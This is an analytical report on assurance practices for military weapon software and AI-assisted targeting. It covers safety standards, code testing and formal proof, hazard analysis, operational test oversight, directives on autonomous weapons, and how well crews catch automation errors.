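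Self-driving cars are also used far more often than many weapons. If a fault appears once in 100,000 encounters with school buses, it would appear about every 17 days on average in a fleet of 3,000 cars that each meet two buses a day. If a weapon had a fault that appeared once in 100,000 firings and was fired ten times in a war, the chance of the fault appearing would be only 1 in 10,000. Waymo found its school-bus fault within weeks of the release and could correct the whole fleet at once, but many weapons will not see enough use for engineers to learn that way.

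Mandatory reporting helps but does not guarantee a full account. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). Koopman notes that Cruise's first two reports to the regulator omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18 per cent of crashes reported to American police involve airbags, so NHTSA could not establish Autopilot's true crash rate. Outsiders can still judge a car against published traffic law, such as the duty to stop for a school bus, but the corresponding rules for weapons are often secret.

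The road cases also differ in whether a driver supervised the car. Overtrust was prominent at Uber and Tesla, which relied on a driver to supervise, but it could not occur in the same way in driverless taxis. A weapon whose operator must approve each shot is more like a Tesla on Autopilot than a Waymo taxi in this respect, so a count dominated by driverless taxis would make overtrust look rarer than it is likely to be among weapon crews.

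## Assurance practices for code and specifications

Many weapons fire too rarely for engineers to learn much from failures in use, so they have to find most faults before a weapon enters service. They use some methods to check whether the code matches its specification and others to look for errors in the specification itself.

### Levels of rigour for weapon software

American weapon programmes use MIL-STD-882, the Defense Department's system safety standard. The current version, revision E, dates from 2012, though AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* dates its latest text to 27 September 2023. According to 2024 slides from NDIA, a defence industry association, a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and expected revisions F and G. But the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, a safety supplement dated 1 May 2026, still refers to revision E.

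Engineers using the standard first rate the worst accident a software function could contribute to, from negligible to catastrophic. They then rate how much control the software has. Together, the two ratings give an index from 1 to 5 that sets the level of rigour, meaning how much checking the function needs. For a function that could kill someone, it works like this:

| What the software does | Index | Required checks |
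|---|---|---|
| Acts by itself, whether or not a safeguard has time to step in | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| Issues a command that someone or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | 2 | The same, without analysis of the code |
| Supplies information that people use in decisions | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
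| Has no effect on safety | 5 | None |

Because analysts study requirements as well as code, this process can find both coding bugs and specification errors. Its weakness is that it requires less analysis of software when a person reviews the output. Software that recommends targets to an analyst could get an index of 3, so nobody would have to analyse its code or design. That is reasonable if the analyst really checks each recommendation, but much less so if approvals take 20 seconds, as they reportedly did with Lavender.

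The standard might also have missed the fault at Dhahran. It covers accidents, meaning unintended death or damage. A Patriot that fires at a friendly jet clearly causes one, but engineers could treat a failure to hit an enemy missile as poor performance and never give the tracking code an index. An index of 1 would have required someone to read the code, and a reader who followed the clock time through the program could have noticed that it was converted in two different ways.

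Little public evidence shows how many accidents the levels of rigour prevent, because nobody has published a comparison of similar weapons developed with and without them. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that MIL-STD-882E provides few specific strategies for reducing a risk once engineers have rated it. Two programmes at the same level may therefore do quite different work.

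### Test coverage in aviation

Civil aviation relies on DO-178C, a standard that sorts software into levels according to what a failure could do to the aircraft. Testers write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code those tests exercise. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose.

At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the program evaluate to both true and false. At level A, for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, they must show that each condition within a decision can change that decision's outcome by itself.

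Suppose a battery should fire only if an object is fast, approaching and not answering an IFF challenge, but the programmer types "or" instead of "and".

| Test | Fast | Closer | No reply | Correct result | Result with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fire | Fire |
| 2 | No | No | No | Hold | Hold |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Hold | Fire |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Hold | Fire |
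| 5 | Yes | Yes | No | Hold | Fire |

Tests 1 and 2 are enough for level B, and the faulty program passes both. Level A requires tests that change one condition at a time, such as tests 3 to 5, and any of these exposes the bug. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations of values, but 11 well-chosen tests can satisfy level A.

None of these measures would have caught the Dhahran bug. The old conversion ran whenever the radar tracked something, so any ordinary tracking test would have covered it. The fault was a missing call, and coverage tools measure only whether existing code has run. DO-178C also requires reviewers to check the accuracy of the program's arithmetic, which would have been more likely to reveal the problem.

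Very few fatal airliner crashes have involved software that departed from its requirements. This is encouraging, but it does not show how much of the safety record is due to coverage rather than to reviews, backup systems and trained pilots. Meeting the standard also does not guarantee correct software. In 2005 a Boeing 777 pitched up sharply after leaving Perth, and Australian investigators found that a software error had let the aircraft use data from a sensor it had already identified as faulty. The 737 MAX crashes better illustrate what coverage cannot catch, because the software that pushed the noses down did what its requirements specified.

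### Static analysis and proof

A static analysis tool examines a program without running it. Simple tools search for code patterns that often cause errors. More thorough ones calculate the range of values that each variable could take and warn if, for example, a number could become too large for its storage. In 2003 a tool called Astrée showed that the main flight-control program of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines long, could not fail in this or several similar ways. Ordinary testing could not have shown this for every possible input.

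Such tools find only the kinds of fault they are built to find, and they can raise many false alarms on less orderly code. The Patriot program subtracted one valid number from another without overflowing or crashing, so a general-purpose tool would not have flagged the operation.

Type checking, a more specific method, would have caught the Patriot fault. Many programming languages let programmers give values different types. If the Patriot's programmers had labelled times from the old and new conversions as different types, an automatic check would have rejected any subtraction that mixed them. The same technique catches a program that compares knots with metres per second. Even a text search for the old conversion would have listed the places that still needed changing.

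Formal proof goes further. Engineers state mathematically what the program must do, and then prove that it does so for every permitted input, with software checking each step. For the Patriot, they might have required the calculated time between two radar detections to be correct to within a thousandth of a second, in which a Scud travels about two metres. Let the detections come at clock ticks *m* and *n*, and let *d* be the tiny error per tick in the old conversion. Mixing the conversions gives:

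0.1*n* − (0.1 − *d*)*m* = 0.1(*n* − *m*) + *dm*

The first term on the right is the true interval, and *dm* is the error, which exceeds a thousandth of a second once *m* passes about 10,500 ticks, or 17 minutes. Nobody could have completed the proof for a battery that ran longer. The engineers would have had to correct the code or write down a limit on running time, which would have exposed the unexamined assumption.

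The best-known success of formal verification is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 its developers proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of code matched their specification, and the proof took about 20 person-years. An American military research programme later installed seL4 on an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Hired hackers who had control of a less critical part of the helicopter's computer failed to break into the rest. This is good evidence that proof can protect an aircraft from intruders, but the trial did not test target identification. Proof also cannot correct a bad requirement. Even if engineers had proved that the Patriot's classification code matched its specification, the system would still have classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile in 2003.

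AI has made bug-finding and proof much cheaper in 2026. There appears to be no public report that anyone has used AI bug-finding or AI-written, machine-checked proofs on the software of a weapon in service or a certified aircraft. This is weak evidence that nobody has, because the code and any work on it would probably be secret. The Pentagon does expect AI to help write its software. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the Pentagon's guidance took effect on 8 September.

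Easier proofs would reduce coding bugs but not specification errors, so specification errors would make up a larger share of the remaining faults. Proofs could also falsely reassure engineers who asked an AI to derive the specification from existing code. A specification derived from the Patriot's wartime program might have included both of its time conversions, and the proof would then have succeeded despite the inconsistency between them.

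### Hazard analysis of an "engage" command

To find specification errors, engineers can start from the harm they want to avoid. Leveson turned her accident model into a method of hazard analysis called STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), which has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For an air defence battery, the losses might be the death of a friendly crew and a missile strike on the defended base.
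2. Draw the control structure. A commander gives orders to an operator, the operator and computer control the launcher, and radar and IFF data flow back.
3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out how each unsafe case could happen, and write a requirement to prevent it.

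Applied to "engage", the third and fourth steps might produce the following:

| Unsafe case | How it could happen | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The battery does not engage a real missile | The clock drifts and the radar looks in the wrong place | Keep tracking errors below a limit for the longest permitted running time |
| The battery engages a friendly jet | Its IFF is broken and its descent resembles a missile's | Do not treat a missing reply as evidence that an aircraft is hostile |
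| A launch comes before anyone has decided to fire | An officer makes launchers ready while the system is in automatic mode | Making a launcher ready must never start a launch |
| A gun fires for too long | It follows a falling target until a friendly ship is in the line of fire | Stop firing if a friendly ship enters the line of fire |

These rows correspond to accidents that have already happened, so the table does not prove that an analyst would have anticipated them. The American missile defence system provides better evidence. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson reports that STPA found so many unrecognised ways for the system to launch an interceptor by accident that the government delayed deployment and testing by about six months. She invented the method and has an interest in its success, but a delay of that length suggests that officials took the findings seriously.

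STPA does not find typing mistakes in code. It also produces no probabilities, which matters because the requirements in the first two rows can conflict. A battery that ignores missing IFF replies will probably shoot down fewer friendly jets but may let more missiles through. Someone still has to decide how much of one risk to accept in order to reduce the other.

### Operating conditions and realistic tests

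A specification is easier to test if it defines the conditions in which the weapon must work. For a Patriot, these might include the speed of its targets, the hours since its last restart, the number of other radars nearby and the share of friendly aircraft that answer IFF queries. Engineers set limits for each condition and decide what the weapon should do outside them. Testers then try values near those limits.

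Testers can't try every combination of conditions. Six conditions with four settings each produce 4,096 combinations, but about 20 tests are enough to include every pair of settings. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004) that most failures in the software they examined depended on only one or two conditions, and none on more than six. The Dhahran failure required a Patriot battery that had been running for many hours and a very fast target, so a test of that pair would have exposed it if testers had included running time as a condition.

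In operational testing, ordinary crews use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as safety allows. This can reveal coding bugs, specification errors and overtrust, because the whole system has to work together. Such tests exposed the Patriot's misclassifications years before 2003, but the Army never fully fixed them.

In the United States, an independent Pentagon office, DOT&E, oversees this testing for major weapons. Its fiscal year 2025 assessment, *Aegis Modernization Program*, describes March 2025 tests on USS Chosin, a cruiser of the same class as Vincennes and Gettysburg. Tracking exercises revealed performance problems in Aegis and in CEC, the network for sharing radar data. The office judged another version of Aegis "not currently operationally suitable" because of low reliability and availability. Tests also continued to find unstable software and unreliable hardware in the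 Aegis displays and the main radar, problems that the office had told the Navy to fix in the previous year's report.

These findings do not explain the Gettysburg shootdown three months earlier, since the tests took place on a different ship. DOT&E does not say whether coding bugs or specification errors made the software unstable, and its assessment of Aegis's combat performance is classified. Mechanical and electrical problems aboard Chosin also cut the test period short. The Navy took delivery of the first destroyer with the newest version of Aegis in June 2023 but does not expect to finish operational testing of that version until fiscal 2028, so a crew could use it for years before DOT&E can judge it.

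Even a complete test programme says little about rare errors. The two Patriot shootdowns in 2003 amounted to about one for every 20,000 coalition flights. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon's rate was lower than that, testers would have to see it ignore about 60,000 friendly flights in a row:

(1 − 1/20,000)^60,000 ≈ 0.05

No armed force will fly that many sorties for a test. Simulations can run that many, but only under conditions their designers included. The Navy is developing a simulation for the newest Aegis but does not expect to finish validating it before fiscal 2028.

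### A smaller test office

In May 2025, defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified the cuts by citing "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that the office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30.

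The office has since recovered a little. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 45 posts in January 2026, including eight for naval warfare, which had 15 before the cuts. The total before the cuts is less certain, because GAO's table for May 2025 adds up to only 89 posts. Whichever starting figure is used, the office had lost about half or more of its posts.

The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some had been cancelled or merged. Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes each, sometimes in unfamiliar fields, and that this increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented problems. Staff have an interest in saying this, and GAO was describing a risk rather than a known case. But GAO also found that a work stoppage on a support contract had disrupted access to test data for about two months.

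Test oversight is thinnest for weapons on a fast track designed to skip some of the usual steps. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), two Democratic lawmakers quote GAO as finding that the test office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such programmes in February 2026. They also note that Congress has since required the department to request enough money for the office to do its job. GAO made 13 recommendations in an earlier review of testing policy, and the department fully agreed with seven. According to the letter, it had carried out none by August.

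Outsiders also have less access to the results. By the end of July 2026 the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that readers now need a department access card, and that an official cited fears that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses. That concern is plausible, since AI is good at combining scattered details. But the reports were one of the few ways for the public to learn that a weapon's software was unstable. According to the watchdog group POGO, which has published links to the files, they were still available at their old addresses in mid-August.

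### Standards for learned systems

The older methods work less well on software that learns from data. One test image may run nearly every line of a neural network's code, so complete statement coverage is almost no evidence that the network recognises tanks. Proving the network correct is also difficult, because there is no complete written rule to check it against.

Car makers divide the problem between two standards, one of which, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a brake controller that crashes. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it, and stricter ratings require more rigorous development. A severe and common hazard gets the top rating, D, if the driver has little chance of controlling it, but only B if control is easy. As with MIL-STD-882, overestimating people's ability to control a hazard leads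 to less checking. This can be risky, as many Tesla drivers have braked late or not at all.

ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that has not malfunctioned, including harm from foreseeable misuse. Uber's test car is an example, because its software held back braking as designed. Engineers list potentially dangerous situations, change the design to address them, and then use simulation and road tests to look for any they missed. This addresses specification errors and performance shortfalls directly. However, the search can never show that no dangerous situations remain, and manufacturers publish too little of their safety work for outsiders to measure how many accidents either standard prevents.

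AMLAS, a method from the University of York, is more specific about the learned part. It leads developers through six stages, which for a tank recogniser might look like this:

1. Define what the recogniser does within the weapon and which hazards it could contribute to.
2. Turn those hazards into requirements, such as finding 95 per cent of tanks in snow and never missing one for more than half a second.
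3. Decide what data those requirements call for, then check that the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Train the model and record the reasons for the main choices.
5. Test it on data that the developers did not use.
6. Install it in the weapon, test it there and monitor it for inputs outside its intended conditions.

Each stage adds evidence to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The third stage should catch missing snow images and wrong labels, the fifth should catch performance shortfalls, and the sixth could catch a coding bug such as a skipped preparation step. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg and colleagues (2022) worked through the whole process for a pedestrian-braking system in a simulator. Their work shows that engineers can follow the method, but it does not show that the method reduces accidents.

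A safety case can also be badly wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was already safe. An AMLAS argument could fail in the same way if the people writing it tried to justify a recogniser rather than look for its faults.

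Two aviation standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, are preparing a joint standard for machine learning (ARP6983 in the United States, ED-324 in Europe). Its first version focuses on models that stop learning before they enter service, which avoids having to certify a system that keeps changing.

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its rules on dependable AI, in November 2024. The rules require ministry teams to manage the risks of an AI system throughout its life and to name people responsible for it. The Pentagon issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024. The US defence act for 2026 calls for a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

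Only some of these documents bind the people who build weapons:

| Standard or method | Status for weapons in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | In force for US programmes |
| DO-178C | Applies if a contract or airworthiness authority requires it |
| STPA and AMLAS | Voluntary |
| ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Written for road vehicles, though weapon programmes can borrow from them |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | In preparation |
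| JSP 936 | In force for the UK Ministry of Defence |
| US manual on testing AI-enabled systems | Issued in 2024 for US operational testing |
| US Directive 3000.09 | In force since 2023, with a revision ordered |

### Directive 3000.09 and its exemptions

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 applies its testing rules to every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, whether or not the department's test office oversees it. The department requires realistic tests against an adaptive enemy, including a search for unexpected behaviour. A weapon must keep each engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request the operator's input.

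Later software changes need tests to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features. The bug at Dhahran, for example, came from a wartime modification. But much of the testing after a weapon's first operational trials takes place "as directed by the DOT&E", and a smaller DOT&E office can direct less of it.

The clause on AI has a different weakness, which is that tests must show the AI is robust "according to design requirements". If those requirements omit snow, a recogniser that fails in snow can still pass. Elsewhere, the directive calls for concrete, testable requirements for all the non-AI parts of a weapon, but for AI it calls for testable requirements that implement the department's ethical principles. One of these principles is that an AI system should have "explicit, well-defined uses". If officials interpret it strictly, the requirements could have to cover conditions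 such as snow.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review, which is a useful check on specifications because someone must reconsider an old design when its use changes.

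However, the directive exempts weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks while an operator supervises. This covers Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx in their usual defensive roles, and these weapons account for most of the friendly-fire cases in the public record. There is a reasonable case for the exemption because they have long histories and must react quickly, but long service did not expose the Patriot's outdated assumptions in time. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

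Software like Maven also doesn't fit neatly into the current definition of a weapon. CSIS argues that treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon would require a new definition. Under the current one, a program that only recommends targets may escape the review even if its recommendations determine what gets hit.

The rules may soon change. The president's order of June 2026 gave the department until 3 September to update the directive. According to the Office of Senator Gallego, its aims included removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing (Gallego, 2026). As of early December, the 2023 version appears to be the latest one public. Congress may also set its own rules. A Senate committee has approved provisions on autonomous weapons, according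 to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The existing review is difficult to evaluate. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon or changed its specification.

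## Assurance practices for operator trust

Tests of code and specifications can show how often a weapon's output is likely to be wrong. The crew also affects whether a wrong output leads to a wrong shot. Assuring a crew means showing that, at the speed and workload of real use, it rejects wrong outputs often enough while still accepting correct ones.

### What a crew test would measure

Testers could plant known errors among a system's correct outputs and count how many the crew accepts. Suppose an army will tolerate crews that accept up to one wrong output in ten. Rejecting five planted errors in a row would prove little, since even a crew that accepts one in five has about a 33 per cent chance of doing that. If the trials are independent, 95 per cent confidence takes many more:

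| Highest tolerated share of errors accepted | Consecutive rejections needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If the crew accepts one planted error, the test for the 10 per cent mark must include 46 errors instead of 29. Crews also need a second pass mark for real threats, because otherwise a crew could pass by refusing every engagement.

The errors have to be rare too. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. A crew that meets 29 errors in an afternoon will probably be more alert than a crew on an ordinary watch. At one error per eight-hour shift, the test would take 29 shifts. An army might pool results across crews to shorten the test, although a good average can hide a crew that performs badly.

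According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when a system has usually been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending. A test in the first quiet hour of a watch would therefore overstate how well the crew catches errors.

Airport software already inserts fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners check during ordinary work, and records whether they notice. Intelligence staff could add known civilian sites to a target queue in the same way, with a lock to prevent anyone from striking them. Showing false missiles to a crew with live launchers would be far more dangerous, so air defence crews would need a simulator.

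Asking operators how much they trust a machine is cheaper than observing how much they depend on it, but their answers are a poor guide to that behavior. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) cite a review of earlier experiments in which people who reported more trust in an aid were not significantly more likely to depend on it.

### Practising with failures

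Seeing a machine fail affects operators more than being told that it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people running a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses in training later checked more of the evidence before accepting its advice. Their checking was still incomplete, and the training did not eliminate errors from following wrong advice.

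Other research also suggests that experiencing failures helps only partly. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more of an automated system's failures when it failed often. But even with an unreliable system, they detected fewer failures than people doing the task by hand.

The Army added the 2003 incidents to Patriot training, and the results were discouraging. But it had not substantially lengthened the training, so this was hardly a fair test. No public experiment appears to compare weapon crews trained with and without automation failures.

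The benefits may also fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. If crews change similarly, an army would need to retest them after months on duty, when long quiet periods have had time to affect their work.

### Showing confidence and the age of data

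A machine can display a confidence level for each output, so that operators know which ones to check. In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, instructor pilots used an aid that diagnosed icing on a simulated aircraft. Pilots who saw continually updated confidence information had fewer ice-related stalls than those who were told only the aid's overall reliability.

Pharmer and colleagues got a less encouraging result. Their volunteers steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions, using an aid that recommended turning left or right. The aid was wrong in 4 of the 32 scenarios that required a turn. People who saw how confident the aid was followed its wrong advice 60.6 per cent of the time, compared with 51.3 per cent for those who did not. The difference was not statistically significant, so it does not show that the display did harm, but it also shows no sign of a benefit.

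The researchers had more success in another experiment, in which they explained beforehand what the aid took into account. Volunteers followed its advice more often and kept a safer distance than volunteers in an earlier study. However, the researchers had also changed the aid to account for the rules of navigation, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of easier-to-understand advice.

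Pharmer and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which making automation more transparent greatly improved accuracy and made people depend on it more. Greater dependence is useful when an aid outperforms its user, but it is a poor measure of success for Patriot crews, whose problem in 2003 was depending on automation too much.

There seems to be no comparable public test of displays that show how old data is. A date beside each target, showing when someone last confirmed the building's use, would help more than the general warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed before the Minab strike. Commanders under pressure could still ignore the date unless the software also blocked approval until someone had checked the record.

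### Judging first and answering for accuracy

An operator who sees the machine's answer first may look only for evidence that agrees with it. Designers can require the operator to make a judgement before the answer appears. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting advice. Taken together, the three designs reduced overreliance on wrong AI advice compared with only explaining the advice. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so crews may try to get round such designs.

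Having operators make their own judgment before they see the machine's is not enough by itself to prevent overtrust. The volunteers in Holbrook's simulated drone strikes committed to an answer before the robot spoke, yet usually changed it when the robot disagreed. Kahn and colleagues also had all the West Point cadets in their study identify the aircraft first, so their results cannot show whether that order protected the cadets.

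Evidence is mixed on whether holding people accountable for accuracy improves their performance. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students made fewer errors of omission and commission when they had to account for their accuracy or their overall performance. When Mosier and colleagues held 25 professional pilots accountable, their performance did not improve significantly. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but other traits of those pilots could explain this.

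Money may not help either. In the experiment on checking figures from emissions reports, payments for good performance had no consistent effect.

Accountability also affects how carefully reviewers check a system's output. A reviewer whose superiors count targets approved per day has a reason to accept the output, even if a written policy encourages careful checking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers working under such targets face no career penalty for overriding a system. Punishing only wrong approvals would create the opposite problem. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that measures against automation bias can lead reviewers to reject sound outputs systematically. The EU law it discusses does not cover military systems, but rejecting sound outputs is more dangerous for a battery under missile attack than for most civilian offices.

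### Workload limits and approval by default

Commanders could limit how many targets each person reviews, basing the limit on crew tests. Suppose reviewers reject 95 per cent of planted errors when they have 30 minutes for each target, 90 per cent when they have 10 minutes and 60 per cent when they have two. An army with a 90 per cent pass mark would then allow six targets per reviewer per hour. No public test provides the real numbers, which would vary with the type of target.

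Kahn and colleagues, citing reporting from late 2024, think early accounts of Israeli officers having only seconds to review Lavender's targets were probably wrong. They think the results reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If so, a stricter confidence threshold would have done more than a limit on targets per reviewer, which would have addressed the wrong problem.

A weapon can also require operator approval by default, as the Patriot's Weapon Safe setting does. This makes an accidental launch less likely, but the operator can still approve firing at a false target. Approval also takes time, and operators under heavy attack may not have enough time to approve each shot.

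The effort needed to reject a target can matter as much as the default. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people checking emissions figures were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work. If approving a target takes one click and rejecting it takes a form, a tired reviewer has a reason to approve. Requiring a written reason for both would remove the difference, and supervisors could audit a sample of the approvals. But it would add work to every decision, so the limit on targets would have to fall.

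### What the rules require

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define those levels. As Just Security explains, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation.

The directive is more specific about interfaces and training. It requires that trained operators can readily understand the interface, including which actions they must take and which the system will take. The system must also give clear feedback on its status, which would have helped a crew like Gettysburg's, who did not know their IFF had failed. Each service must certify that its operators are trained in the system's capabilities and in using it with appropriate judgement, and must periodically review that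 training so that crews understand the system's limits in realistic conditions.

Before some autonomous weapons enter service, senior officials must verify that the weapons' interfaces and training "have been demonstrated to allow" such judgement. This is the closest requirement to a crew test, but the Department of Defense sets no error rate that a crew must meet. Defensive weapons such as Patriot are exempt from this requirement too. The directive assigns one official to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the machine's autonomy, but it contains no equivalent for the people supervising the machine.

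Two American military standards cover human engineering, the design of equipment around what people can do. MIL-STD-1472 sets criteria for displays, controls and alarms, and MIL-STD-46855 covers task analysis, workload analysis and user testing. A weapon's contract can add performance targets for its crew, but neither standard sets a general rate at which crews must reject false targets.

British policy from 2022 calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Depending on the weapon, that can mean supervising it in real time or setting limits on its operation beforehand. The policy also requires the relevant people to adequately understand an AI system and its outputs. Like the later JSP 936 rules, it seems to leave measuring that understanding to each project.

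An international declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges governments to train personnel to reduce automation bias. Like the other published rules described here, it sets no pass mark, though a secret test plan may contain one.

American legislators have proposed more detailed rules. The Senate committee's draft defence act would require ways for operators to intervene, records of how a system selected its targets, and a repository of failures and near misses, according to Arms Control Today. The US House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) would require the department to identify the commander or operator responsible for each use of force. For five years, it would also require the commander or operator to verify targets with a second source. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*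 (2026) reported that this source could not be AI. Such a check would be a better safeguard than a second signature, because two people looking at the same screen can be misled by the same error.

These rules need staff to enforce them. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that GAO found the office overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete.

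### Human approval at machine speed

Critics argue that human approval is weakest in the situations where militaries most want automation. ARI argues that automation bias is strongest when engagements are fast and communications are broken, and that nobody may be able to step in under those conditions. CSIS expects that future operators will not be able to keep up with the volume of data or the pace of decisions.

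Slower decisions are not necessarily safer. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, points to the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo. People were involved throughout, yet the military was preparing to board the ship and already had aircraft in the air when someone discovered the error. It is unclear whether the discovery came from a routine check or luck.

The main reply is that a machine cannot reject a target on the grounds that its own specification is wrong. Petrov doubted a warning system that was following its rules, and the Patriot officers who held fire on fifteen apparent missiles had stopped believing their system. A second program with different sensors can catch some of these errors, but its designers may have made the same assumptions as the first team, while a person can notice a situation that neither team considered.

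One rejection can also prevent many later mistakes. Suppose ten former military buildings are now schools, and a reviewer checks them one at a time, with a 35 per cent chance of rejecting each. If a rejection affects only that building, the reviewer will approve 6.5 schools on average. If the first rejection suspends every target with an equally old record, the average falls to about 1.8. The improvement comes from acting on the first doubt, since the reviewer is equally good at spotting schools in both cases. That did not happen with the analyst's 2019 note about Minab.

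In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Ramos (2026) uses his own mistake to argue for human judgement. In August 2009 he was leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated an approaching enemy, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

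Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor data and pointed out contradictions might have helped, but he would not let it make the decision. He argues that soldiers in close combat have to infer intent from context. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and a system that matches patterns in pixels does not understand the difference.

Ramos argues more convincingly about responsibility than about accuracy. A human made the mistake, but that does not show that a machine would have done worse. The exhausted officer, who had three agreeing reports, faced much the same problem as the Patriot command centre. Ramos also accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as high altitude, the open ocean and structured airspace. This exception is too broad, because the Tornado, the F/A-18 and Flight 655 were all lost in the air, where identification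 was supposed to be easier.

The time available and the crew's access to independent information help indicate whether human review can catch errors. An analyst with an hour and a second source of information can effectively check a target list, while an operator with ten seconds and one symbol on a screen mostly adds delay. Against a ballistic missile, the more useful human decision may come earlier, when a commander chooses whether to switch on automatic mode, over what area and for how long. That commander also needs to know which friendly aircraft will be flying there.
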